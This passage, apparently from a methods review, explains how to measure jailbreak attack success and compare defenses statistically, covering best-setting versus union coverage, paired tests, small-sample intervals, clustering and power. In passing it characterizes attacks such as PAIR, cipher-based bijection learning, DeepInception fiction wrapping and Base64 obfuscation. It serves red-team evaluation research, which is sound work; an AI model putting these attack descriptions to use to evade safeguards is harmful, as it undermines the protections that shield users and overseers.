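Attackers can also vary the settings of an attack. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, object to the habit of reporting only the setting that worked best. They propose also reporting the mean over all tested settings and the union coverage, which is the share of prompts that at least one setting breaks.

The experiment tested two attacks on 100 HarmBench prompts. PAIR ran with one of three sets of instructions for the model that revises the prompts, and with one, two or three rounds of revision. Bijection learning, which teaches the target model a cipher and then sends the request in it, ran with 36 combinations of cipher strength and number of teaching examples.

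| Attack and target model | Best setting | Mean of all settings | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69% | 40% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 52% | 93% |
| Bijection, Mistral-7B | 81% | 16% | 100% |
| Bijection, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7% | 85% |
| Bijection, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 3% | 43% |

(For PAIR, union coverage combines the three sets of instructions at three rounds.)

Maple and colleagues argue that reporting only the best setting is not enough, because attackers can use all the settings, not just the best one, and different settings break different prompts. A developer who protects against only the best setting would miss 18 to 33% of the prompts in these tests.

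The gap is real for an attacker with that many tries, but it doesn't show that varying the settings helps, because trying three settings also means trying three times. The study reports no reruns of a single setting that could separate the two effects. In the layered-safeguards study, repeated runs of one attack had correlations of 0.62 on Vicuna and 0.30 on Llama-2. If reruns of PAIR's best setting on Mistral were similarly correlated, and the success probabilities followed a beta distribution, three runs of that setting would break about 81% to 90% of the prompts, a range that includes the observed 88%.

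The mean has a different weakness, since it depends on which settings the researchers include. The best bijection setting on Mistral left all 26 letters unchanged, so it used no cipher. The six settings without a cipher had a mean of 66%, not far below the best result of 81%. The overall mean fell to 16% because the other 30 settings used ciphers that mostly failed, and adding more such ciphers would lower it further. Attackers have little reason to use settings that don't work, so this mean is a poor measure of the threat. Reporting each setting's success rate and the number of tries would be more informative than reporting only the mean or the best result.

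### Equal budgets

Any-of-*k* rates are comparable only at the same *k*. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on Vicuna: rewriting the request, and DeepInception, which wraps it in layers of fiction. Rewriting led by 32 points when it was allowed up to 25 answers per request and DeepInception only one. When both were limited to five, rewriting trailed by 50 points. The experiment used only 50 requests, and the new limit also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

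Attacks that produce the same number of answers can require very different amounts of computation. The appropriate budget for comparing them depends on what limits the attacker. By the estimate cited earlier, GCG needs 256,000 runs of the network for each prompt, enough to generate about 512 answers of 500 tokens. If computation is the limit, a fair comparison would set one GCG attack against several hundred repetitions of the plain request. If the limit is the number of messages the attacker can send before the provider blocks the account, a GCG attack prepared on another model may need only one message.

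Some unequal comparisons can be fixed. One such comparison sets a single GCG answer against 392 answers from Generation Exploitation. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest testing 392 of the 500 suffixes that GCG produces during its search. They also recommend that a new jailbreak be required to beat *k* repetitions of the plain request if it is counted as successful when any of *k* tries works.

### Why the maximum is a noisy statistic

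Reporting the worst of several runs is a natural response to the RepNoise and TAR results, but the highest attack success rate tends to rise with the number of runs. Suppose two defenses are equally good, each with an average attack success rate of 20% and a standard deviation of 4 points between runs. If the results follow a normal distribution, the worst of five runs will average 24.7% and the worst of twenty 27.5%. Researchers who test their own defense five times and an equally good rival twenty times would, on average, find their own nearly 3 points better.

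Using the same number of runs for each defense removes this bias, but comparing maxima is still noisier than comparing averages. With five runs per defense, the standard error is 2.5 points for the difference between the two averages and 3.8 points for the difference between the two maxima. A maximum also depends on a single run, so one judging error or software fault can determine it.

When each run either succeeds or fails, researchers can choose *k* in advance and use all the runs to estimate the any-of-*k* rate. Feng and colleagues describe a formula for this from research on code-writing models. If *c* of *n* runs succeeded, the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain at least one success is

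1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. For an attack that succeeded in 3 of 20 runs, the estimated chance of success within five tries is 60%. Researchers can apply this to defenses with different numbers of runs, as long as each has at least *k*. The estimate is still noisy, since one success in 20 would have given 25% and five would have given 81%.

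### Claims that something can or cannot happen

One genuine success is enough to refute a claim that attackers can never remove a safeguard, without any statistics. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses) an "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticism of comparisons. A person should read the harmful answer to check that the success is genuine before anyone relies on it. The TAR result is hard to dismiss as a judging error because WMDP has fixed correct answers.

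A defense can still be useful after an attack succeeds against it. If a safeguard lowers the success rate of a fine-tuning run from 100% to 20%, an attacker needs five runs on average instead of one, which may matter if each run is expensive. If attacks have succeeded against two defenses, showing which is better requires estimating the attack success rate against each at the same budget, and those estimates are uncertain.

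Failed attacks are much weaker evidence that a defense cannot be broken. An attack that succeeds on 45% of runs still has a 5% chance of failing five times in a row, so five failures rule out only success rates above about 45%, at 95% confidence. Twenty failures lower that limit to 14%, and about 300 lower it to below 1%. Even then, the limit applies only to the attack tested, and a longer warm-up was enough to make an unreliable attack on TAR consistent.

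Qi and colleagues suggest that developers state which attacks a defense is meant to withstand, as makers of safes do. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe resists an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A developer could similarly claim that an attacker who makes ten fine-tuning runs of a specified kind has at most a 5% chance of success. For that to be true, each run must have at most about a 0.5% chance of success. Supporting the claim with 95% confidence would take about 580 runs with no successes.

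## Intervals and tests for the difference between two methods

Papers often give each attack success rate its own error bar, and readers compare two methods by checking whether the bars overlap. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), a proposal for evaluating language models with Bayesian statistics, makes this a rule and declares a difference only when the intervals do not overlap. Defenses X and Y from the first section fail that test because their intervals (about 4% to 16% and 12% to 28%) overlap. Yet the gap between their success rates is 2 standard errors, just past the usual threshold for significance.

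Requiring that two 95% intervals not overlap is too strict because two rates are rarely at opposite ends of their intervals by chance at the same time. If each rate has a standard error of *s*, the intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 2 × 1.96 × *s*, or 3.9*s*. But the standard error of the gap is √2 × *s*, so a gap of 2.8*s* is significant. When the intervals just touch, the p-value is about 0.006.

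Checking whether one rate lies outside the other's interval is too lenient, since a gap can pass with a p-value as high as 0.17. Wang's *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* points to a table in Meta's Llama 3 report where the 95% intervals are about ±7 points. With intervals that wide, a gap must be about 10 points to be significant, and many of the gaps in the table are smaller.

Arawjo (2026) writes in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that reading overlapping error bars by eye "does not answer the question". Researchers need an interval or a test for the difference itself.

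### Unpaired and paired comparisons

The standard error of 5 points calculated earlier for the gap between X and Y is unpaired: it treats the two errors as independent, as if the defenses had faced different prompts. If both face the same 100 prompts, researchers can instead subtract the outcomes prompt by prompt and analyze the 100 differences. This is a paired comparison, and its standard error is

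standard error of the gap = √( (variance of X + variance of Y − 2 × covariance) / *n* ).

The covariance measures how much the defenses tend to fail on the same prompts. For yes-or-no outcomes, it is the share of prompts that break both defenses minus the product of the two failure rates, which is the share expected if the failures were unrelated. A prompt that breaks one defense tends to be more likely to break the other, so the covariance is usually positive, and subtracting it removes the variation that both rates share because they were measured on the same prompts.

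Suppose the attack breaks both defenses on 6 prompts, only X on 4, only Y on 14, and neither on 76. The covariance is 0.06 − 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.04, so the variance of the difference is 0.09 + 0.16 − 0.08 = 0.17. Including the covariance reduces the standard error from 5 points to 4.1 and narrows the 95% interval for the gap from 0.2–19.8 points to 1.9–18.1.

McNemar's test is the standard paired test for yes-or-no outcomes. It uses only the 18 prompts that broke one defense but not the other. If X and Y were equally good, each of these prompts would be equally likely to break either one. The p-value is the chance that 18 fair coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 4 to 14, which is 0.031. Unpaired tests on the same data give p-values of 0.046 with the normal approximation and 0.073 with Fisher's exact test.

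The two failure rates alone don't determine the paired result. In each row of this table, X fails on 10 prompts and Y on 20:

| Both fail | Only X fails | Only Y fails | Standard error of the gap | Exact McNemar p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 5.4 points | 0.10 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 | 5.0 points | 0.08 |
| 6 | 4 | 14 | 4.1 points | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.0 points | 0.002 |

The unpaired test assumes that X's outcomes are independent of Y's. When the same prompts break both defenses, that assumption is false and the test has less power than a paired test. McNemar's test allows for this dependence, but both tests assume that the prompts are independent of one another, and neither accounts for how the results would vary if the defenses were retrained. A paired test requires both defenses' outcomes on every prompt, so researchers who copy a rival's percentage from an earlier paper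 can only run an unpaired test.

### What pairing and averaging gain

Pairing removes only prompt noise. Two models generate their answers to a prompt independently, so response noise never cancels in the difference, and researchers have to reduce it by averaging several answers. Wang calculated what each step gains on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for two models that solve about half of them:

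| Analysis | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6 points | 12 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

The combination works so well because, after pairing, most of the remaining noise usually comes from the responses. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the paired prompt noise was typically less than half the response noise. In a comparison of two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, it was about a sixth of the response noise.

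Wang also found that the paired variance with one answer per prompt is close to *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of a single model's score. Readers can therefore use the standard error of one model's rate as a rough standard error for the gap. One explanation is that models of similar ability have nearly the same chance of success on each problem. If those chances follow a particular U-shaped distribution, with most problems nearly always solved or nearly always failed, the paired variance is exactly *p*(1 − *p*). A paired variance of that size is equivalent to a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' outcomes. For X and Y, whose outcomes correlate at 0.33, the rule gives a standard error of 3 or 4 points, depending on which defense's rate one uses, while the actual standard error is 4.1 points.

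All of Wang's data come from tests with correct answers. For safety tests, the correlation between outcomes shows how much pairing would help. When two methods have similar rates, pairing multiplies the standard error by √(1 − correlation). On Vicuna, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* reports correlations between 0.47 and 0.72 for nine pairs of defenses, so pairing would cut the standard error by 27% to 47%. Repeated runs of the attack with no defense had a similar correlation of 0.62. Nearly all the noise left after pairing therefore comes from the attack runs, as Wang's findings would suggest, and averaging several runs would reduce it.

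*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested systems that detect harmful prompts and answers. Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% of 1,100 harmful prompts and PolyGuard caught 92.9%. Their separate 95% intervals overlap, and an unpaired test gives a p-value of about 0.05. But Qwen3Guard caught 34 prompts that PolyGuard missed, and PolyGuard caught 12 that Qwen3Guard missed, which gives a McNemar p-value of 0.002. Across ten pairs of leading systems, the counts imply correlations of roughly 0.25 to 0.7 between the two systems' results on the same prompts. Repeating the test five times, mostly at temperature 0, hardly changed any system's results, so averaging over repeated runs would gain almost nothing, but using more prompts would help.

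Pairing matters less when the gap is large. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) compared two variants of the same 100 attack prompts against a defense. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the target, one type of attack succeeded on 52% of prompts in one variant and 28% in the other. The exact McNemar p-value is 0.000003, and an unpaired test would have given about 0.0005, which is still convincing. Pairing matters more when the effect is small. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) changed a statement of religious affiliation in 2,500 loan applications and found that Claude Sonnet 4 approved minority-religion applicants 3.7 percentage points more often. McNemar's test gave a p-value below one in a million, but an unpaired test could have given one as high as 0.009.

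### Small sets and rates near zero

The usual interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate, relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent outcomes follow a normal distribution. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows how this interval fails on small prompt sets. If an attack never succeeds, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has zero width. With 1 to 3 successes in 100, the interval extends below zero. In simulations with 100 prompts and true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

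Good defenses push success rates towards zero, where the approximation is worst. Three alternatives avoid the problem. The Wilson interval contains every true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one, using the standard error that the true rate would produce and not the one estimated from the data:

Wilson interval = ( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

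The Clopper-Pearson interval contains every rate that an exact binomial test would not reject. It includes the true rate at least 95% of the time but tends to be wider than necessary. A Bayesian interval is computed by updating a prior distribution with the data. The usual prior treats all rates as equally likely. With that prior, *s* successes in *n* prompts give a beta distribution with parameters 1 + *s* and 1 + *n* − *s*, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution.

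| Successes in 100 | Normal | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% | 0.0% to 3.6% |
| 2 | −0.7% to 4.7% | 0.6% to 7.0% | 0.2% to 7.0% | 0.6% to 7.0% |
| 10 | 4.1% to 15.9% | 5.5% to 17.4% | 4.9% to 17.6% | 5.6% to 17.5% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single rate. For paired differences, they recommend a Bayesian method that models the correlation between the two sets of outcomes. Arawjo found in simulations that a simpler method by Bonett and Price was more reliable in the worst cases. This method adds one to each of the two counts of prompts on which the methods differ and two to the total number of prompts, then applies the ordinary paired formula. For X and Y, this gives an interval of 1.4 to 18.2 points, close to the 1.9 to 18.1 above. The choice of interval method matters more when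 a defense almost never fails.

An exact McNemar test can't reach significance unless the methods differ on at least six prompts. If one defense fails on none of 100 prompts and another fails on five, the p-value is 0.06. Arawjo recommends the "mid-p" version of the test, which is less strict because it counts only half the probability of the observed split. The mid-p value is 0.03 in this example and 0.019 for X and Y.

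Choosing a suitable interval for each rate doesn't make up for comparing methods with an unpaired test. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defenses, uses Wilson intervals because several of its rates are near 0 or 1, but it uses unpaired chi-squared tests for its overall comparisons.

### The bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty without a formula, by treating the tested prompts as a stand-in for the population they came from. For X and Y it works like this:

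1. Draw 100 prompts at random from the 100 tested, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. For each drawn prompt, take the recorded outcomes under both defenses, and compute the gap.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Use the standard deviation of the gaps as the standard error, and the middle 95% of them as the interval.

The paired bootstrap keeps the pairing by drawing both methods' outcomes for a prompt together. Drawing separate sets of prompts for X and Y would give the unpaired standard error of 5 points. Wang shows that, for an average, the paired bootstrap gives the same variance as the paired formula, so here it would give 4.1 points and have no advantage over the formula.

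Resampling is more useful for quantities without a simple formula. *Fair ASR* (2026) compares jailbreaks by plotting success rates against the number of calls to the target model. It resampled the harmful requests 2,000 times, each time recomputing every method's whole curve on the same resampled requests. The resulting uncertainty bands include noise from the attack runs only to the extent that this noise is independent across requests.

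On small sets, the bootstrap has much the same weakness as the normal interval. If no attack succeeded, no resample contains a success, and the interval has zero width. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow on small sets. Arawjo advises against them below 100 prompts because none of the versions tested on paired yes-or-no data reached 95% coverage, even with 100 prompts.

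### Choosing what to resample

Researchers have to draw units that match their claim. They draw answers for a claim about the prompts they tested, prompts for a claim about new prompts, and checkpoints for a claim about new training runs. If they draw units that aren't independent, the interval will be too narrow.

Jailbreak tests often build many attack prompts from one harmful request. If each request has *m* variants, and the outcomes of two variants of the same request correlate at ρ, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the design effect:

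design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

Even a small correlation within groups can greatly reduce the effective sample size when the groups are large. Waibl and colleagues use one set that combines 620 harmful requests with nine kinds of attack. Its median design effect is 1.8, which implies a correlation of about 0.1. Another set builds more than 8,000 attack prompts from only ten harmful requests. The implied correlation is lower, about 0.06, but the design effect is about 53, so the whole set is equivalent to around 155 independent prompts.

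Researchers can correct the standard error by treating each request as a cluster. For a paired comparison, let *d* be the difference in outcome on a prompt (1, 0 or −1). The clustered formula, which Miller recommends for language-model tests, is

standard error = (1/*n*) × √( sum over requests of [sum of (*d* − average *d*) over the request's prompts]² ).

If the differences within a request tend to have the same sign, the inner sums are large and the standard error grows. Suppose the 100 prompts used on X and Y came from 20 requests with five variants each, and the differences correlated at 0.25 within a request. The design effect would be 2, the standard error would rise from 4.1 points to 5.8, and the gap would no longer be significant. The design effect depends on the correlation between differences, which can be lower than the correlation between outcomes because subtracting the outcomes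 removes the effect of a request being easy to break under both defenses. When Waibl and colleagues used a clustered version of McNemar's test, two of ten differences between jailbreak detectors were no longer significant.

The bootstrap version draws whole requests and keeps all their variants. A two-level bootstrap also redraws the variants or answers within each drawn request. For an average, this second step counts some noise twice, because the measured results for each request already contain it. For other quantities, it can also cause bias. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) measured how many of 100 harmful requests an attack could break at least once in 100 tries, and bootstrapped the requests and then the tries. Redrawing the tries gives a request with one success a 37% chance of losing it, but a request with none cannot gain one. The intervals therefore often lay mostly below the measured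 value, and the paper used only their lower ends, as conservative bounds.

None of these corrections works well with few clusters. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this on mathematics problems generated from templates. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. In the second case, intervals that treated the problems as independent covered the true score 51% of the time, and a bootstrap over templates covered it 85% of the time. On a programming test, a bootstrap over code repositories covered the true score 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one, because resampling a single repository always returns the same repository.

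To correct for this, Qiu estimates ρ from earlier results and multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage for average scores back to between 93% and 98%. Nobody has yet tested the correction on jailbreaks, but a safety benchmark built from ten requests clearly has the same problem, and published per-prompt results from earlier models could be used to estimate ρ.

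### One checkpoint as a cluster of one

Claims about training methods often rest on one training run per method, which gives each method only a single cluster. Suppose researchers train each defense once and collect 25 answers to each of 100 prompts. If they treat the 2,500 outcomes per defense as independent, the standard error of the gap is 1 point. But retraining alone contributes about 3 points if seeds vary as much as Chang and colleagues found, and resampling the answers cannot reveal that variation.

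With several checkpoints per defense, researchers can draw both checkpoints and prompts with replacement and use the outcome of each drawn checkpoint on each drawn prompt. Sellam and colleagues proposed this method for their 25 copies of BERT. With very few checkpoints, it understates the variation between them, by about 11% with five and 29% with two. More simply, researchers can average the outcomes for each checkpoint and compare the two groups of averages with a t-test, which accounts for the small number of runs. To be significant, the difference between the group means must exceed 2.31 standard errors with five checkpoints per defense and 4.30 with two. The t-test treats the prompts as fixed, so a claim about new prompts must also account for variation between prompts.

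### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model estimates all these sources of variation together. For a jailbreak test it could take the form

log-odds of success = defense + request + checkpoint,

where the log-odds are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The model estimates a separate effect for each defense, but treats the effects of requests and checkpoints as random draws from distributions whose spread it also estimates. If a request has only a few results, the model pulls its estimate towards the average, which statisticians call partial pooling. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting Bayesian models of this kind. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fitted one to 29,923 results from 54 models on nine agent benchmarks.

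*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* found that methods that ignore the grouping can produce spurious differences between models. The clustered bootstrap avoided this, but its estimates changed about four times as much with the amount of data as the hierarchical model's did. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a hierarchical Bayesian model reached the right coverage on small clustered sets, but the test favored it because the simulated data came from the same kind of model.

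Such models can also be too simple. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), which includes a safety benchmark, gives each prompt its own baseline to account for repeated answers. This allows some prompts to be harder than others, but assumes that a change of conditions shifts the log-odds equally on all of them. A defense that stops role-play attacks but does nothing against ciphers would violate this assumption, and the interval for new prompts would be too narrow. Researchers can let the defense's effect vary between prompts, but this requires more data. A single checkpoint provides no information about the variation between checkpoints, so any estimate of that variation depends entirely on the prior. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* uses its first run to estimate how much variance each part of the test contributes, from the attacks to the human annotators, so that its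 organizers can choose the size of the next run.

### A comparison of seven models

In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) tested seven open models on the same 250 prompts, 50 from each of five attack families, and sampled one answer per prompt from each model. The main judge, a language model, classified between 17.2% and 62.0% of each model's answers as at least partly harmful. They compared the models with Mann-Whitney tests, which are unpaired and, for yes-or-no data, amount to comparing two proportions. They found significant differences in 14 of the 21 pairs of models but did not correct for the number of tests.

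A paired test might have separated more of the models. Gemma2-9B gave harmful answers to 26% of the prompts and Phi-4 to 20%, and an unpaired test of that difference gives a p-value of about 0.11. Both models were much weaker against hypothetical framing and obfuscation than against the other three attack families. That pattern alone implies a correlation of about 0.31 between the two models' results, which lowers the p-value to about 0.05 in a paired test. If the models also tended to fail on the same prompts within a family, the p-value would be lower still.

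Clustering could instead make the intervals too narrow. The 50 obfuscation prompts use a handful of encodings, such as Base64 and pig Latin, and a model that can't read an encoding will probably answer none of the prompts written in it. If six encodings had about eight prompts each and outcomes correlated at 0.3 within an encoding, the 50 prompts would give only as much information as about 16 independent ones. The intervals are based on the t-distribution, which is adequate for the overall rates but not for single families. For example, four models gave no harmful answers to the 50 direct requests, so their t-intervals have zero width, whereas a Wilson interval extends to 7%.

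Niloy and Rahaman tested defenses on only 20 prompts per model. A system prompt that reminds the model to refuse harmful requests cut the number of successful attacks from 10 to 2 on Mistral-7B and from 9 to 1 on Llama-3.1-8B. They don't report which prompts changed, but the exact McNemar p-value is below 0.04 for both models whichever prompts they were. A keyword filter left 7 successful attacks on Mistral and 5 on Llama. The difference between the reminder and the filter can't be significant on either model alone, because the smallest possible p-values are 0.06 for Mistral and 0.13 for Llama. The data therefore support the claim that the reminder reduced the measured success rate, but not the claim that it worked better than the filter.

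That reduction also depends on a faulty judge. The defense tests used a rule-based judge that looks for refusal phrases and missed those written with curly apostrophes. In the main test, the success rates with this judge were 16.8% for Llama-3-8B and 40.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, a gap of about 6 standard errors. With the language-model judge, they were 17.2% and 18.4% (p = 0.73). Niloy and Rahaman report this and call the gap an artifact.

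Arawjo recommends a correction called prediction-powered inference for such cases. People label a random subset of the answers, and researchers subtract the judge's average on that subset from the human average. They then add the difference to the judge's average over all answers. The interval includes the uncertainty of this correction. With a fairly good judge, whose scores explain 40% of the variance in the human labels, the estimate is about as precise as one from 1.5 times as many human labels alone. Niloy and Rahaman offer their model responses and judge outputs on request, so others could apply this correction and the paired tests to the main comparison.

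## How large a difference an experiment can detect

Niloy and Rahaman could have worked out in advance that 20 prompts per model were too few to distinguish between two defenses that both work fairly well. They needed only to guess the true rates and calculate the standard error those rates imply.

### Where the factor of 2.8 comes from

Researchers usually aim for a power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of the size they assume. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that the experiment would detect with that probability.

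An experiment detects a difference if the measured gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, chance would push the measured gap below the threshold half the time, so the power would be 50%. For 80% power, the true gap must be large enough that only 20% of measured gaps fall short. In a normal distribution, 20% of results lie more than 0.84 standard errors below the average, so

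minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error of the gap.

If defenses X and Y truly fail on 10% and 20% of prompts, 100 prompts per defense give an unpaired standard error of 5 points and a minimum detectable effect of 14. The true gap of 10 points is only 2 standard errors, which gives a power of 52%. Solving for the number of prompts gives

prompts per method = 2.8² × [ *p*(1 − *p*) for X + *p*(1 − *p*) for Y ] / gap².

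| True rates | Power with 100 prompts per method, unpaired | Prompts per method for 80% power, unpaired | The same, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 52% | 200 | 100 |
| 10% and 15% | 19% | 680 | 350 |
| 10% and 12% | 7% | 3,840 | 1,930 |
| 40% and 50% | 30% | 380 | 190 |
| 0.5% and 1% | almost none | 4,670 | 2,470 |

The last column assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two methods' outcomes, near the low end of what the layered-safeguards study found on Vicuna. Even with pairing, showing that a rate of 10% is better than one of 12% takes far more prompts than the 520 in AdvBench.

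The last row comes from Kaur, who calculated the power of eight public test suites to detect a drop in harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Power was 18.7% for HarmBench, 22.6% for AdvBench, and 59.3% for the largest suite, which has 2,100 questions. These percentages fit a one-sided test, which looks for a change in only one direction. With the usual two-sided test, AdvBench's power would be about 15%. If the initial harm rate were 8%, half of the suites would be large enough to reliably detect that it had halved. Kaur assumed these rates rather than measuring them, and two of the suites don't measure harmful answers, so the figures reflect the suites' size, not their quality.

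All these calculations treat prompts as independent. If prompts come in groups, researchers have to multiply the number of prompts by the design effect. In Kaur's example, 25 prompts per template with a correlation of 0.1 give a design effect of 3.4. Detecting 10% against 20% without pairing would then take about 670 prompts instead of 200.

### When more answers stop helping

Miller gives a version of the formula for paired comparisons with several answers per prompt:

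*n* = 2.8² × ( ω² + σ²(X)/*K* + σ²(Y)/*K* ) / δ².

Here *n* is the number of prompts, δ the minimum detectable effect, *K* the number of answers per prompt from each method, and σ² each method's response variance. The term ω² is the variance across prompts of the difference between the two methods' success probabilities. It is small if the same prompts are hard for both methods.

Miller's example compares two models whose chances of answering a question correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between the models. These assumptions make ω² equal to 1/12, so detecting a 3-point difference requires 727 questions even without response noise. With response noise and 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable effect from 12.9 points to 6.8. Miller mistakenly uses 1/9 for ω², and so reports 969 questions and a fall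 from 13.2 points to 7.5.

For X and Y, the answer depends on how failures are spread over prompts. As before, suppose the attack on Y never works on 60% of prompts, works on 40% of tries for another 30%, and works on 80% of tries for the remaining 10%. Suppose the attack on X works on half of tries for 20% of prompts, half from each of the two groups where Y can fail, and never works on the others. Then ω² is 0.032, and the response variances are 0.05 for X and 0.088 for Y. The three add up to 0.17, the variance of the paired difference in the previous section.

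| Answers per prompt | Minimum detectable effect with 100 prompts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11.6 points |
| 2 | 8.9 points |
| 5 | 6.8 points |
| 10 | 6.0 points |
| 25 | 5.4 points |
| unlimited | 5.0 points |

Sampling ten answers per prompt nearly halves the minimum detectable effect, and sampling more can lower it by at most one more point. In general, extra answers stop helping once the response variance divided by *K* is well below ω². If most of the randomness comes from the attack's search, researchers have to rerun the whole attack, because new answers to the same attack prompt don't reduce that noise.

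### Training runs as a second level

For a claim about training methods, each training run counts as one observation. If each method's true rate has a standard deviation of *s* between runs, the difference between two methods' average rates over *R* runs each has a standard error of *s*√(2/*R*), even with unlimited prompts and answers. When *s* is 3 points and each method has three runs, the standard error is 2.4 points.

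With three runs per method, the t-test requires a gap of 2.78 standard errors instead of 1.96, which raises the multiplier on the standard error from 2.8 to about 3.8. The smallest detectable difference is therefore about 9 points, rather than the 6.9 points that a multiplier of 2.8 gives. It is 17 points with two runs per method, 6 with five and 4 with ten. Response noise raises the figure for three runs from 9 points to about 12 when there are 100 prompts and one answer to each.

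A realistic value for *s* is 3 points. Chang and colleagues' models varied by 2.1 points when only the post-training seed changed, and by 3.4 points when pretraining was also rerun. A paper that trains each defense three times and reports a 4-point improvement would therefore have little chance of showing that the improvement comes from the method.

### Dividing a budget

How many answers to collect per prompt depends on what each costs. If attacking a new prompt costs *c*(prompt) and one more answer costs *c*(answer), the smallest standard error for a given budget comes from

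*K* = √( [σ²(X) + σ²(Y)] / ω² × *c*(prompt) / *c*(answer) ).

Beyer and colleagues estimate that running GCG on one prompt takes as much computation as generating 512 answers. With the variances above, it is then most efficient to generate about 47 answers per prompt, though 25 would be only 3% less efficient. For plain requests, where a new prompt takes no more computation than another answer, one answer per prompt is most efficient.

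Researchers should rerun an attack only after they have used every suitable request. A second run on an old request takes as much compute as a first run on a new one, but only the new request also reduces prompt noise. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reached a similar plan from pilot data, in which differences between test items accounted for about 80% of the variance. Its method used new items first and turned to reworded prompts once the items ran out. A simpler strategy of one call per item stopped improving when no new items were left.

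When questions are plentiful, repeating measurements on each one reduces the number of questions a fixed token budget can cover. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026), a study of AI agents that search for evidence before answering, compared three designs with a target of about 34 million tokens each. The designs covered 446 questions with two searches each and one reading of the evidence, 298 questions with three searches, and 174 questions with two searches and five readings.

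Another approach is to choose each prompt to sample based on the results so far. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) tested this on several benchmarks, including JailbreakBench. The method concentrates on uncertain prompts, so it can leave others unsampled for some time. After collecting twice as many answers as there were prompts, it had sampled only 51% of the prompts in JailbreakBench, and its estimate for the rest came entirely from the prior. It had sampled every prompt by the time it had collected four times as many answers as prompts.

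Variation between training runs also affects how the answers should be divided. The next table compares ways to divide 1,500 answers per method, using the X and Y variances and 3 points of variation between training runs. It assumes that retraining raises or lowers the rate equally on all prompts, and that the 3-point figure is known from earlier work.

| Training runs per method | Prompts | Minimum detectable effect |
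|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 12.2 points |
| 3 | 500 | 7.7 points |
| 5 | 300 | 6.6 points |
| 10 | 150 | 6.2 points |
| 15 | 100 | 6.5 points |

Going from one run to three helps most. The gain beyond five is small, and the table doesn't include the cost of training, so five runs would usually be better than ten.

### What low power does to significant results

Low power also exaggerates the differences that an experiment finds. With 100 prompts per method and true rates of 10% and 15%, the standard error is 4.7 points, so a measured gap must be at least 9.1 points to be significant. Every significant result therefore overstates the true gap of 5 points by at least 80%.

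Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call the average size of a significant estimate, divided by the true effect, the exaggeration ratio. They also calculate how often a significant estimate has the wrong sign. For unpaired comparisons with 100 prompts, the results are:

| True rates | True gap | Average significant gap | Significant gaps in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
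| 10% and 20% | 10 points | 14 points | almost none |
| 10% and 15% | 5 points | 12 points | 0.6% |
| 10% and 12% | 2 points | 11 points | 11% |

Statistically significant gaps are about the same size whether the true gap is 10 points or 2, so their size is little guide to the true gap. At 80% power, the exaggeration ratio is only 1.12. According to Gelman and Carlin, exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below 50%, and wrong signs become a problem when it is below 10%.

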